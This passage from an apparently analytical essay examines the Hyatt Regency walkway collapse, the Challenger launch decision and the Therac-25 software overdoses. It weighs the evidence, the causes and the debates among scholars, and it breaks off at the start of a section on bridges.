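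Duncan testified that he made one relevant calculation, of the shear force in the sides of the beam, but G.C.E.'s files contained no record of it. The mayor's office tried and failed to get the original design calculations for the federal investigators. The claim that nobody calculated the load on the connection is therefore an inference from missing records and the result. The inference is strong because anyone who had done the calculation correctly would have seen that the load had doubled.

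City officials had also reviewed the walkways in March 1978, but the surviving notes are about fire. The city and the architects agreed to enclose the steel in gypsum board, which made up about 13% of the weight of a typical finished span. The federal investigators could not tell whether anyone had adjusted the structure to allow for that weight.

Bernhardt describes several pressures on the project. Construction had started before the design was complete, two of the engineers who knew the design best had left G.C.E., and Havens had passed its unfinished shop drawings to an outside firm. These pressures contributed by making a mistake more likely, but a competent check would have caught this one anyway.

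### The roof collapse of October 1979

On October 14, 1979, while the hotel was still under construction, more than 2,700 square feet of the atrium roof collapsed. The cause was poor workmanship on a roof connection and was not directly related to the walkways, but the collapse gave everyone involved a reason to re-examine the atrium. The owner and architect agreed to pay G.C.E. an additional fee to check its entire design.

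Gillum promised the owner's representative that he would personally look at every connection in the hotel. G.C.E.'s report to the architects included the sentence "we then checked the suspended bridges and found them to be satisfactory". According to the Missouri Court of Appeals, the engineers had checked only the roof steel.

The owner also missed a chance. G.C.E. testified that it had asked three times for an on-site representative during construction, and that the owner had not agreed because of the cost. An engineer on site might have noticed the connection, though the same firm had already approved it on paper. Inspectors visited in August 1979, but their report listed the hanging walkways as inaccessible.

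According to the architect's daily log for October 30, which the National Bureau of Standards quotes, fitters were refusing to work on the fourth-floor walkway because of a comment by the team then inspecting the atrium's connections. The quoted passage does not include the comment, so it is unclear whether the team was warning about the rods.

Nobody on the project appears to have realized before the collapse that the load had doubled. Aloha had a bulletin about its joints, but no document in the Hyatt case identified the danger. Every engineer's training covered the general principles, but nobody carried out the check that would have applied them to this connection. In the terms used earlier, this was mainly a process failure. Better channels for reporting concerns would have done little good because the engineers had no specific concern to report.

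### The licensing case and the change in practice

The bureau's task was to find the most probable physical cause, so its inquiry ended with the connection. Missouri's licensing authorities also investigated who should have checked it. The state board filed a complaint against Duncan, Gillum and G.C.E. in February 1984. After 27 days of hearings, an administrative commission issued a 442-page decision in November 1985, finding gross negligence. The board then revoked both engineers' licenses and the firm's certificate, and the appeals court upheld the revocations in 1988.

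Gillum argued that engineers customarily left such connections to the fabricator, and that nobody can be responsible for drawings made by another company's staff. The argument has some force, since Bernhardt confirms that steel fabricators in the Kansas City area usually designed most typical connections. But this connection was not typical, and the drawing did not assign its design to Havens. The Missouri Court of Appeals rejected the defense on a broader ground. Under Missouri law, an engineer who seals the plans is responsible for the whole engineering project unless the engineer expressly disclaims part of it, and custom cannot override a statute.

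The commission defined gross negligence as "conscious indifference to a professional duty". The court held that the engineers would have deserved discipline even if the walkways had never fallen, because the owner had received a building that violated the code. In principle, this reasoning protects the verdict from hindsight bias, but Rechtien still suspects that the scale of the disaster influenced the court.

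Other bodies were more lenient. A grand jury found no evidence of illegal action by the design professionals. The board of the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE) suspended an engineer from membership for three years. According to US Deadly Events' *1981 — July 17, Hyatt Regency Walkway Collapse, Kansas City, MO*, the board held the engineer "vicariously responsible" but not guilty of gross negligence.

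The profession's response mostly concerned who is responsible for a design. According to the Texas A&M case, ASCE adopted a report stating that structural engineers have full responsibility for design projects. A 1984 congressional report suggested that building codes require inspections of critical structural parts, and the International Building Code now requires them. Bernhardt adds that neither site inspections nor city building departments can be relied on to find design errors, and recommends that a second experienced engineer in the firm check the calculations and details before any drawing goes out for construction.

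## Challenger: a known weakness and a dispute about how well it was understood

Nobody working on the Hyatt Regency seems to have noticed the danger before the walkways fell. Shuttle engineers, by contrast, had been writing about a weak joint in the booster rockets for more than eight years, and they spent the evening before Challenger's launch arguing about it. On January 28, 1986, hot gas escaped through one of those joints, and the shuttle broke apart about 73 seconds after liftoff.

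Most of the evidence comes from the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, usually called the Rogers Commission after its chairman, William Rogers. Its 1986 report has enough detail for readers to test both the Commission's conclusions and those of its critics.

### How the joint was supposed to seal

Each booster was a steel tube filled with solid fuel, assembled at the launch site from four stacked segments. The bottom edge of one segment, the tang, slid into a U-shaped channel, the clevis, on top of the segment below. Two rubber O-rings, each 0.28 inches thick, circled the booster in grooves in the clevis and pressed against the tang. The primary ring was meant to hold back the gas, and the secondary ring was meant to do so if the primary failed. Putty shielded both from the heat.

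At ignition, the joint had to seal itself in well under a second:

1. Gas from the burning fuel pushed on the putty, which compressed the air behind it and forced the primary ring into the gap between tang and clevis.
2. The same pressure bent the tang and clevis apart, an effect called joint rotation. The gap at the primary ring grew by up to 0.029 inches, opening fastest after 0.2 to 0.3 seconds and almost fully after 0.6.
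3. The ring had to follow the moving metal, either by springing back to its round shape or because gas got behind it and pushed it across.
4. If the ring was too slow, hot gas blew past it and burned the rubber away.

Rubber springs back more slowly when it is cold. The Rogers Commission found that a compressed ring was five times more responsive at 75°F than at 30°F, and estimated that the coldest part of the failed joint was about 28°F. Cameras recorded puffs of smoke from the joint starting 0.7 seconds after ignition. A flame appeared at about 58 seconds and burned into the shuttle's external fuel tank.

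Besides cold, a tight joint and the putty could also keep a ring from sealing. In the Commission's small-scale tests, rings with a starting gap of 0.020 inches usually sealed even at 25°F. With a gap of 0.004 inches, the average in the failed joint, they failed at 25°F and did not seal consistently below 55°F. The smaller gap pressed the ring against every wall of its groove, so gas could not get behind it. Putty could also hold back the gas until the gap was already wide. The Commission says that people had apparently not fully appreciated the putty's effect before the accident.

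### What engineers knew by the end of 1985

Morton Thiokol, a company in Utah, made the rocket motors, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama supervised the work. The Commission traced what each had learned about the joint.

| Date | What they learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | A water-pressure test showed that the joint opened under pressure, although Thiokol had calculated that it would close | Thiokol planned no further tests of the effect. Leon Ray, a Marshall engineer, called leaving the design alone "unacceptable" |
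| 1978–79 | Two Marshall memos objected to the design, the first warning of hot gas leaks and "catastrophic failure" | The Commission found no reply |
| November 1981 | Hot gas eroded a primary ring by 0.053 inches on the second shuttle flight | Nobody reported it to the top-level review for the next flight |
| December 1982 | Marshall's managers accepted that the secondary ring might not work once the joint had rotated | They listed the joint as Criticality 1, and headquarters waived the requirement for a backup |
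| January 1985 | On the coldest launch so far, at 53°F, soot got past the primary rings of two field joints (those assembled at the launch site) | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but is acceptable" |
| June 1985 | In a bench test at 50°F, a ring had not regained contact with the metal after ten minutes | Thiokol sent Marshall the results in August |
| July 1985 | Marshall learned that a primary ring in a nozzle joint had never sealed in an April flight, and that gas had eroded the secondary | Marshall imposed a launch constraint, then waived it for six flights in a row |

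Criticality 1 meant that the failure of a single part could destroy the vehicle and kill the crew. After the classification changed, several managers still treated the secondary ring as a working backup. They testified that they expected it to fail only if the parts fit together unusually badly. The official list did not mention that exception, and some documents at Thiokol and Marshall still had the old classification, which assumed a backup.

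Engineers also set limits on how much damage they would tolerate. Thiokol calculated that a gas jet could erode at most 0.090 inches of a ring that had sealed, and a laboratory test showed that a ring would still hold with 0.095 inches missing. That left a margin of about 5%, although later tests suggested that a ring could lose 0.125 inches and still hold. The nozzle ring that failed in April 1985 had lost 0.171 inches. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, explained that the calculation applied only to rings that sealed, and this one had not.

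Marshall blamed the leak check, in which technicians pumped air between the two rings before launch. At low pressure the putty could hide a bad seal, so they raised the pressure. But the higher pressure blew holes in the putty, and the holes let jets of hot gas reach the rings. According to the Commission, the share of flights with damaged nozzle rings rose from 12% to 56% and then to 88% as the pressure increased. Mulloy agreed in testimony that the check could cause the damage he was worried about.

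Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned the company's head of engineering in a memo of July 31, 1985, that the same thing could happen in a field joint. If it did, he wrote, it would be "a jump ball" whether the joint held, and the result could be "loss of human life". Thiokol set up a task force the next month. In October one of its members wrote a report that began with the word "HELP!" and complained of constant delays.

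The launch constraint did not automatically prevent a launch. Mulloy had the power to waive it, and he understood it as a duty to discuss the problem before each flight. On January 23, 1986, five days before the launch, Marshall's tracking system recorded the problem as closed. Thiokol had proposed closing it, although work on a repair continued. Asked why, Brian Russell, the Thiokol engineer who wrote the request, said, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy called the entry an error.

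### The teleconference of January 27

On the afternoon before the launch, Thiokol's engineers heard that the temperature in Florida might fall to 18°F overnight. After a preliminary call, the main teleconference began at about 8:45 p.m. Eastern time, linking Thiokol in Utah, Marshall in Alabama and the Kennedy Space Center in Florida. The Commission's account of the teleconference relies on testimony, and witnesses disagreed about its tone and some of the words used.

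Boisjoly argued that cold would make the primary ring slower to seal. During the first 0.17 seconds after ignition, the secondary ring could still seal the joint if the primary failed, but after that it became less likely to as the gap widened. A slow primary ring might therefore fail when it no longer had a reliable backup. When asked to put numbers on the risk, Boisjoly said, "I couldn't quantify it." Somebody pointed out that soot had also got past the rings on a flight at 75°F, and he replied that the 53°F flight had left far more soot.

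Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, then recommended not launching below 53°F. This was the lowest temperature at which a shuttle had flown, and nobody had shown that the joint became dangerous just below it. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a flight, and recalled saying something like they might have to wait until April.

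Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about thirty. Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, another engineer, kept arguing against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then agreed to recommend a launch. They reasoned that the primary ring could survive three times the worst erosion yet seen, and that the secondary ring would seal if the primary failed.

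Lund later testified that Thiokol had always had to prove to Marshall that it was ready to fly, but that evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". The Commission concluded that Thiokol's management changed its position to accommodate a major customer. Mason denied that Marshall's remarks had affected him much.

NASA's shuttle management had four levels, from Level IV, the contractors, up to Level I, headquarters. Mulloy and his superior, Stanley Reinartz, were at Level III. A colleague had suggested alerting Arnold Aldrich, the program manager at Level II, but Reinartz decided against it. At about 11:30 p.m., Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich and discussed the rough seas facing the booster recovery ships, but they did not mention the O-rings.

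At 5 a.m. they told Marshall's director, William Lucas, that Thiokol had raised a concern and that they had resolved it. Lucas was outside the formal chain for launch decisions and told nobody higher up. Aldrich, Jesse Moore at Level I, the launch director and the director of the Kennedy Space Center all testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections.

### Why the Commission named two causes

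The Commission's report covers the physical failure in Chapter IV, "The Cause of the Accident", and the launch decision in Chapter V, "The Contributing Cause of The Accident". The Commission identified the failed seal from flight data, photographs, wreckage and tests, and used testimony and memos to explain why people had agreed to fly with it.

The chapters also imply different remedies. Chapter IV attributes the accident to a faulty design that was too sensitive to temperature, dimensions, reuse and several other factors. A postponement would have left that design in place for the next cold day. Chapter V attributes it to a process in which the people who approved the launch did not know about the recent joint problems or Thiokol's first recommendation. It concludes that they were "highly unlikely" to have gone ahead if they had known all the facts.

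The division only roughly separates physics from management, because people had also chosen the faulty design. Chapter VI connects the two: it describes how Thiokol and NASA's booster office failed to understand or respond to their own test results.

### What the temperature data showed

The Commission found that managers had considered temperature only for flights with damaged rings. Seven earlier flights had damaged field joints, at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F, and plotting only those shows no clear trend. A trend appears when the undamaged flights are included. The counts below cover the 23 earlier flights whose boosters were recovered. They come from data in Simonoff (1999), *The Flight of the Space Shuttle Challenger*, a worked example for statistics students.

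| Joint temperature at launch | Flights with damaged field-joint rings | All flights | Share damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53–63°F | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| 66–70°F | 2 | 10 | 20% |
| 72–81°F | 1 | 9 | 11% |

It is uncertain whether anyone used a damage-only plot that night. The statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley wrote in the introduction to their 1989 analysis of the data, reprinted in Cherry's university handout *Challenger*, that such a plot played an important part in the discussion. Simonoff says that two Thiokol employees supplied a damage-only table later, as an example of the reasoning, and that the charts Thiokol faxed were less informative. Boisjoly's testimony fits Simonoff's version better, since it describes an argument about two flights, at 53°F and 75°F.

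Higher leak-check pressure does not by itself explain the trend. All four cold flights took place after the pressure used to check field joints for leaks had risen to 200 pounds per square inch, which made damage more likely at any temperature. But the Commission's flight-by-flight table shows that among the 15 flights checked at that pressure, all four cold ones had damaged field joints, compared with two of the 11 warmer ones.

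Simonoff fits a logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how a probability changes with some other quantity. If *p* is the chance of damage to any one of the six primary field-joint rings and *T* is the temperature in Fahrenheit, the fitted equation is:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = 5.085 − 0.1156*T*

At the forecast temperature of 31°F, *p* is about 82%. The standard errors give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 16% to 99%, so the estimate is imprecise. Simonoff's estimate is 96%, but it excludes the 75°F flight as an outlier. That choice is questionable because people cited that flight against the engineers.

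A damaged O-ring does not necessarily destroy a shuttle. Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley estimated the chance of a catastrophic field-joint failure as at least 13% at 31°F, compared with about 2% at 60°F. Because the 13% was itself uncertain, they also derived a range of possible values, with a mean of at least 16%. All such figures depend on what *Bayesian Reanalysis of the Challenger O-Ring Data* (Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz, 2008) calls an "enormous extrapolation", since no shuttle had flown within 22°F of the forecast temperature. Even with that uncertainty, an estimated 13% chance of disaster would have been a strong reason to delay the launch.

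### The dispute over the engineers' charts

Edward Tufte, a specialist in the display of data, put much of the blame on the engineers' charts. In *Visual Explanations* (1997), he argued that the engineers had reached the right conclusion but had not shown the evidence for it. Their charts scattered damage and temperature across separate pages and left out most of the flights. Tufte plotted damage against temperature for every flight on a single graph, with the forecast temperature far to the left, and argued that nobody who saw it would have dared to launch.

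Boisjoly answered in *Representation and Misrepresentation* (2002), written with the philosopher Wade Robison and two other colleagues. They objected that Tufte's graph used temperatures the engineers did not have that night and mixed the temperature of the rings with that of the air. They also said it measured the wrong thing, because his damage score gave a lot of weight to erosion, while the engineers were worried about blow-by, in which gas gets past a ring before it seals.

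The objection about blow-by is the stronger one. The Commission's table lists blow-by in a field joint on only two earlier flights, one at 53°F and one at 75°F. A plot of blow-by on every flight would have shown one case among four cold launches and one among 19 warm ones. This is much weaker evidence than the table of all damage. The engineers' case depended on how much soot each flight had left, which Boisjoly tried to show with photographs.

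The objection about missing temperatures is harder to assess. Mulloy testified that the 53°F figure was calculated specifically for that launch, which suggests that there was no ready list of temperatures for the other launches. But Thiokol was confident that 53°F was the lowest so far, so it must have had at least a rough idea of the others. The Commission held that a careful analysis of past flights would have revealed the link between O-ring damage and cold, and that neither NASA nor Thiokol had done one. Somebody should have done that analysis in the year after the 53°F flight, and the engineers who had a few hours to prepare charts that evening do not deserve most of the blame for its absence.

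### Three explanations of the decision

The Commission's main explanation, as summarized in *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, is that managers knew or should have known of the hazard and failed to inform senior officials. The events of the night before the launch and the 1985 reviews support this. In February 1985, an 18-page analysis that mentioned low temperature had been cut to a one-page chart by the time it reached Level I, and the chart left out temperature.

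But headquarters already knew about the joint erosion, because Thiokol and Marshall had briefed officials there on every earlier case in August 1985, while advising that it was safe to keep flying. The Commission found that briefing detailed enough to require corrective action before the next flight. Poor communication explains why nobody above Mulloy, Hardy and Lund had a chance to stop the launch, but not why those three, who heard the engineers' case in full, supported it. The officials who later said they would have stopped it may have been influenced by knowing that seven people had died.

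In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Diane Vaughan disputed that managers had knowingly broken rules to meet a schedule. She argued that, over several years, engineers and managers had examined each new anomaly, found a technical reason to accept it, and then used it as the baseline for judging the next one. Vaughan called this process the *normalization of deviance*, and investigators used the idea after NASA lost the shuttle Columbia in 2003.

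The history of the O-rings fits this account closely. The designers had expected no erosion at all, yet within a few years reviewers were approving flights because the erosion was within past experience. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, compared this reasoning to Russian roulette. Vaughan's claim that people followed the rules is less well supported. No launch rule covered the joint's temperature, and Mulloy could cite the contractor's signed recommendation to launch, but NASA's procedures required Marshall to report launch constraints to Level II, and it did not.

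Normalization also explains the earlier flights better than the last one. Boisjoly testified that he had been comfortable with flying under normal conditions, meaning within the range of past flights. The engineers who had helped make erosion acceptable refused to extend that acceptance to 31°F, and their managers overruled them.

Downer disagrees with Vaughan, as with Turner, because the fatal anomaly may have looked like all the others before the accident. There is evidence for this view. The Commission found that neither NASA nor Thiokol fully understood how the joint sealed. The bench test was also ambiguous, because the ring lost contact for 2.4 seconds even at 75°F, yet rings had usually sealed in flight at that temperature with the help of gas pressure. A headquarters official recalled that people in the program thought of the boosters as "probably one of the least worrisome things".

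Even so, this anomaly had stood out from the others before the accident, not just in hindsight. By the end of 1985 it had a Criticality 1 listing, a launch constraint, a task force and a memo predicting deaths. The belief that the joint would hold at 31°F also lacked the good grounds that Boeing had for its original belief about fuselage cracks, because no flight and no test of a complete joint had come close to that temperature in launch conditions.

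The engineers knew that cold made the joint less reliable, but they could not calculate when it would fail. This uncertainty allowed Marshall's managers to dispute the danger, but nobody had to resolve it to prevent the accident. In the first call of the evening, Thiokol had suggested waiting until noon or the afternoon, when the air would be warmer. The failure was mainly one of authority and incentives, because the engineers could not stop the launch themselves and had to prove the danger to managers who wanted to launch.

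## Therac-25: software errors, missing interlocks and unheeded reports

Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25 radiation machine massively overdosed six people, three of whom died from the effects. Its maker, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), did not find a fault that could explain the injuries until after the fifth overdose, whereas Thiokol's engineers were worried about a particular joint before Challenger flew. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, pieced the events together from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files. They had little direct evidence of how AECL managed and tested its software, so they inferred much of it from correspondence.

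### Two beams and one turntable

The Therac-25 treated cancer with either electrons or X-rays. For tumors near the surface, it used an electron beam, which magnets spread out to a safe concentration. For deeper tumors, it fired an electron beam at a metal target to produce X-rays, which a cone-shaped filter evened out. The filter absorbed so much of the radiation that X-ray treatment needed about 100 times the beam current of electron treatment.

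The equipment for each mode sat on a turntable, which the computer rotated to put the right parts in the beam's path. A third position held a mirror and an ordinary light to show the operator where the beam would fall. The beam was never supposed to come on in that position. The main danger was a beam of X-ray strength with the turntable out of the X-ray position, because no target or filter would then stand between the beam and the patient.

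Makers of such machines traditionally guarded against this with *interlocks*, devices that physically or logically prevent a machine from entering a dangerous state. On the Therac-25, AECL replaced many of the hardware interlocks with software checks.

### The six overdoses

A single treatment typically delivers about 200 rads (the unit of absorbed radiation the clinics used). The estimates below are uncertain because clinics that later simulated the faults measured very different doses.

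| Date and place | Estimated dose (rads) | Effect on the patient | First explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 3, 1985, Marietta, Georgia | 15,000–20,000 | Lost a breast and the use of an arm | AECL told the hospital's physicist that the machine could not fail to spread the beam |
| July 26, 1985, Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Severe hip damage; died of cancer in November | AECL suspected a faulty switch |
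| December 1985, Yakima, Washington | Unknown, probably much lower | Chronic ulcer, which surgeons repaired | AECL ruled out the machine, and the hospital settled on "cause unknown" |
| March 21, 1986, Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | Paralysis; died five months later | AECL suggested an electrical fault |
| April 11, 1986, Tyler, Texas | Over 4,000; AECL measured 25,000 | Brain damage; died three weeks later | The hospital's physicist and the operator traced it to fast typing |
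| January 17, 1987, Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | Died in April | AECL found a second software error |

### Tyler: a correction that only part of the program registered

On both occasions at Tyler, the operator typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons. This was a common slip, because most treatments used X-rays. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and pressed the return key repeatedly to get back to the bottom of the screen. She had done this so often that it took her less than eight seconds.

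The program consisted of several tasks that took turns on one processor and exchanged information through shared variables. One task read the keyboard, another set up the beam and a third positioned the turntable.

| Stage | Operator | Beam settings | Turntable |
|---|---|---|---|
| First entry | Types "x" and moves to the bottom of the screen | The program loads the X-ray settings | X-ray position selected |
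| Next eight seconds, while the program sets the magnets that steer the beam | Goes back, changes "x" to "e" and returns to the bottom | Still X-ray, because this task misses the change | Electron position, because this task registers the change |
| Treatment | Sees "beam ready" and presses "B" | X-ray strength | Electron position, with no target or filter |

Programmers call this a *race condition*, because the result depends on which of two activities finishes first. The fault did not appear when someone typed slowly. After the second accident, Fritz Hager, the physicist at Tyler, worked with the operator until they could reproduce the fault at will. AECL's engineer could not reproduce it until Hager explained how fast he had to type.

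The program had a check for such corrections. It set several magnets, with a delay for each, and if a certain flag was on, it checked for changes to the prescription during each delay. But it turned the flag off at the end of the first delay, so it missed any change made during the later ones. Another variable recorded that the cursor had reached the bottom of the screen, but not whether it was still there. According to Leveson and Turner, the program also seems to have had no check that the beam settings matched the turntable's position.

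### Yakima: a counter that returned to zero

On January 17, 1987, the operator at Yakima turned the turntable to the mirror position to check how the patient was lying. The operator then gave the "set" command, which should have moved the turntable to the treatment position. While the machine was getting ready, the program repeated a set-up routine several hundred times. In simplified form, the routine and the check that depended on it worked like this:

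```
on each pass:
    add 1 to Class3
    if Class3 is not 0, check the turntable
    if Class3 is 0, skip the check
```

Class3 occupied one byte of memory, which can hold only whole numbers from 0 to 255. Adding 1 to 255 returned it to zero, so the program skipped the check on every 256th pass. The operator happened to give the "set" command during one of those passes. The program detected no fault and turned on the full beam, which struck the mirror and scattered onto the patient. AECL fixed the error by setting Class3 to a fixed nonzero value on each pass instead of adding 1.

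These two errors account for three of the six overdoses. Nobody has established what caused the others, although Leveson and Turner think software was probably responsible at Hamilton too. An official at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, suspected the same error as in the 1987 Yakima accident.

### Why the errors reached patients

The Therac-20, an earlier model, contained the same software error that caused the Tyler accidents, but it injured nobody because its protective circuits worked independently of the computer and would not let the beam turn on. Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiation therapy center in Chicago, had noticed that the center's Therac-20 blew fuses whenever a new class of students began using it, sometimes three times a week. After the Tyler accidents, Borger experimented with the students' unusual ways of editing prescriptions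 and found that the same error was responsible for the blown fuses.

AECL developed the Therac-25's software from that of the Therac-6 and borrowed routines from the Therac-20. Both older machines had kept their hardware interlocks, so their safety record was little evidence that the software was safe. Huff and Brown (2004), in *Integrating Ethics Into a Computing Curriculum*, point out that the FDA nevertheless cleared the Therac-25 as equivalent to existing machines, which spared AECL a more rigorous review. Leveson and Turner conclude that safety is "a quality of the system in which the software is used", and that a program's safety record does not carry over when the program is reused in a new machine.

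AECL's March 1983 safety analysis could have exposed the problem. It used a fault tree, a diagram that works backward from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it. But the analysts assumed that testing had reduced programming errors, and explicitly left out any that remained. They put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, and the wrong mode at 4 in a billion, without justifying either figure. These figures seem to cover only hardware faults and random disturbances, so they did not apply to what happened at Tyler.

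AECL did little testing of the software. One person had written it over several years, and AECL later told the FDA that no single test plan or report existed for it. AECL's quality assurance manager told users that it had tested the software for 2,700 hours, then explained under questioning that this meant 2,700 hours of use. Leveson (1995) argues in *Medical Devices* that AECL confused reliability with safety. The software worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone, and the Tyler machine had treated more than 500 patients over two years.

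The operators could not make up for the missing protection. Many error messages consisted of the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64, which the operator's manual did not explain. One therapist reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. Most of these only paused the machine, and the operator could resume treatment by pressing "P".

At Tyler the screen showed "Malfunction 54", which an AECL technician later said meant a dose either too high or too low. It also showed only 6 of 202 units delivered, because the intense beam had overwhelmed the sensors that measured it. During the first accident the operator pressed "P", as usual, and the beam hit the patient again as he was getting up from the table. She could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken.

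### Reports that nobody put together

AECL could not reproduce the Hamilton fault but suspected one of the small switches that indicated the turntable's position. It redesigned the switch system and told hospitals that the hazard rate had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude", or 100,000 times, but told the FDA that it could not be firm about the cause. When a patient at Yakima developed a striped burn that December, the hospital's staff did not believe that the machine had overdosed her, partly because of AECL's figure. They x-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes.

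In September 1985, a consultant to the Hamilton clinic recommended a device to check the turntable's position independently of the computer. Canada's radiation regulator asked AECL for one in November, and the clinic's lawyer did so in January 1986. AECL did not install one. The regulator also wanted dose-rate malfunctions to stop treatment completely, so that operators could not resume treatment by pressing "P". AECL instead let operators resume three times instead of five.

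Meanwhile, the injury reports arrived separately:

- **Marietta:** The hospital's physicist asked AECL later in June 1985 whether the beam could come on without spreading. The patient sued in the fall, but AECL did not investigate.
- **Yakima:** The hospital wrote to AECL in January 1986. AECL replied that neither the machine nor an operator's mistake could have caused the burn, and that there had apparently been no similar injuries.
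- **Tyler:** After the first accident, Hager asked whether AECL knew of any other overdoses. By his account, its staff said no, although AECL had itself investigated the one at Hamilton.

Huff and Brown attribute these denials to poor internal communication. The company knew about the lawsuit, but the engineers who answered the hospitals apparently did not. That explanation is plausible for the Marietta accident but weaker for the one in Hamilton, which had led to a recall and changes to every machine.

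AECL may also have had an earlier warning about the software. Its quality control manager testified that the company found a "cursor up" problem at Marietta and another clinic in early 1985 and again that summer, and each time believed it had fixed the problem. Leveson and Turner could not determine whether this problem was related to the error at Tyler.

The hospitals had little chance of seeing the pattern themselves. US rules required manufacturers to report injuries to the FDA, but hospitals did not have to report them to anyone. After the Hamilton accident, AECL sent American users a letter that asked them to check the turntable by eye but did not mention that a patient had been hurt.

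### Why repairing each error did not make the machine safe

In April 1986, AECL sent users a letter telling them to remove the cap from the cursor-up key and disable the switch beneath it with tape. The FDA objected that the letter described neither the defect nor the danger, and demanded a full repair plan. AECL and the FDA exchanged drafts, and the FDA repeatedly asked for details and a test plan. They were still doing this when the second Yakima overdose happened. AECL's quality assurance manager said the changes planned after the Tyler overdoses would have prevented it, but nobody had yet installed them.

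In February 1987 the FDA listed two more errors that could expose patients unnecessarily. Certain editing keys could start the beam, and the program could replace a very low dose with a stored value without notifying the operator. A later safety analysis found four more potentially hazardous parts of the system that AECL's plan did not cover.

Leveson and Turner argue that finding and correcting individual errors is the wrong way to make such a machine safe. Virtually all complex software will sometimes behave unexpectedly, so a single software error should never be enough to cause a catastrophe. The history of one machine cannot prove that every complex program contains another error, but interlocks are justified as long as nobody can rule one out. An FDA director wrote in February 1987 that nobody could rule out another error.

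That month, American and Canadian regulators had AECL advise hospitals to stop routine treatment. AECL's final plan, in July, added a hardware circuit that would shut off the beam after one abnormal pulse, an independent monitor of the turntable's position and interlocks tied to that position. It also included more than 20 software changes. Huff and Brown say nobody reported further accidents with these machines. Because AECL changed hardware and software together, this record does not show which changes mattered most. The Therac-20 is better evidence for the interlocks, because the error remained in that machine but the hardware made it harmless.

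Other manufacturers do not seem to have learned the lesson. In *The Therac-25*, Leveson (2017) wrote that engineers still often replaced hardware safeguards with software and trusted reused programs too much, and that overdoses in radiation therapy had continued.

### Could the programmers have known about race conditions?

Huff and Brown, a psychologist and a computer scientist who teach the case, question how much blame the programmers deserve. Work on the Therac-6 software began in 1972. Methods for keeping simultaneous tasks from interfering with each other existed by then, but Huff and Brown consider them hard to understand and say that university courses neglected their practical use. The Therac's computer also lacked one hardware solution, an instruction that reads and changes a shared variable in a single step. They think programmers in 1972 were unlikely to know enough to avoid race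 conditions. They add that programmers commonly marked a condition as true by adding 1 to a variable, as in the Yakima error, because it saved processor time.

However, Dijkstra had already described the problem in *Cooperating sequential processes* (1965). He warned against relying on the relative speeds of tasks and gave a "manually operated input station" as an example of why those speeds may be unknown. He also explained that a shared value can change after a task reads it but before the task acts on it, which is close to what happened at Tyler.

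Dijkstra used the phrase "a tremendous mystification" for a method that handled any number of tasks, not for the less complicated method by the mathematician Th. J. Dekker to which Huff and Brown apply it. Dijkstra went on to offer a much simpler method, the semaphore, a special shared variable that makes tasks wait their turn. By the time work on the Therac-6 began, others were building on these ideas. *Structured Multiprogramming* (Brinch Hansen, 1972) proposed a notation that would let a computer detect many timing errors before a program ran, and *The Programming Language Concurrent Pascal* (Brinch Hansen, 1975) described a language with built-in tools for concurrent tasks.

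Publication doesn't show that working programmers had read any of this. In *Programming Concurrent Systems* (2023), Butler Lampson, who was building such systems at the time, supports Huff and Brown on that point. He recalls that willpower usually seemed enough in the 1960s and early 1970s, and that Dijkstra's work seriously influenced most system builders only by the late 1970s. The problem with code from 1972 is therefore best described as knowledge that programmers had not yet absorbed. But AECL adapted that code for the Therac-25 around 1976 and did not have the commercial version ready until late 1982. The Therac-6 produced only X-rays, so the confusion between two modes must have entered the software later.

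The missing instruction matters less than Huff and Brown suggest. AECL repaired the Tyler error by turning off the flag later and adding an ordinary shared variable to record whether the cursor had left the bottom line. The Yakima repair was simpler, and neither needed a special instruction or advanced theory. The programmer had foreseen that an operator might make changes during the magnet delay, because the Tyler code already checked for them, but the check was faulty.

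Huff and Brown concede that the state of the art "hardly exonerate[s]" the programmers, because people writing the operating software for such a machine had a responsibility to learn about race conditions. They also fault AECL's safety analysis, its reuse of software and its handling of reports. None of these failures depended on what programmers understood in 1972, so AECL was still at fault as an organization even if we excuse the programmers.

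The organizational lesson does not apply in the same way to every overdose. Better handling of reports could not have saved the first patient, in Georgia, who needed a safer design. The turntable monitor that AECL declined to install might not have helped at Tyler, where the turntable was in the position the operator had asked for, but it would probably have revealed the fault at Yakima in 1987. AECL's reasons for removing the interlocks are poorly documented, so it is hard to say how much cost influenced the decision. The failure of the 1983 safety analysis is clearer, because AECL had made software largely responsible for protecting patients and then left software errors out of the analysis. Its managers could have seen that problem without understanding race conditions.

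## Tacoma Narrows and the Millennium Bridge: knowledge that had not reached the designers

Before the Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed in 1940 and the London Millennium Bridge swayed in 2000, engineers had published reports of similar trouble on other bridges, but those reports had not changed how people designed new ones. The failure to use published knowledge played a larger part in these two cases than in the Therac-25 accidents.

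### Suspension bridges in the wind before 1940

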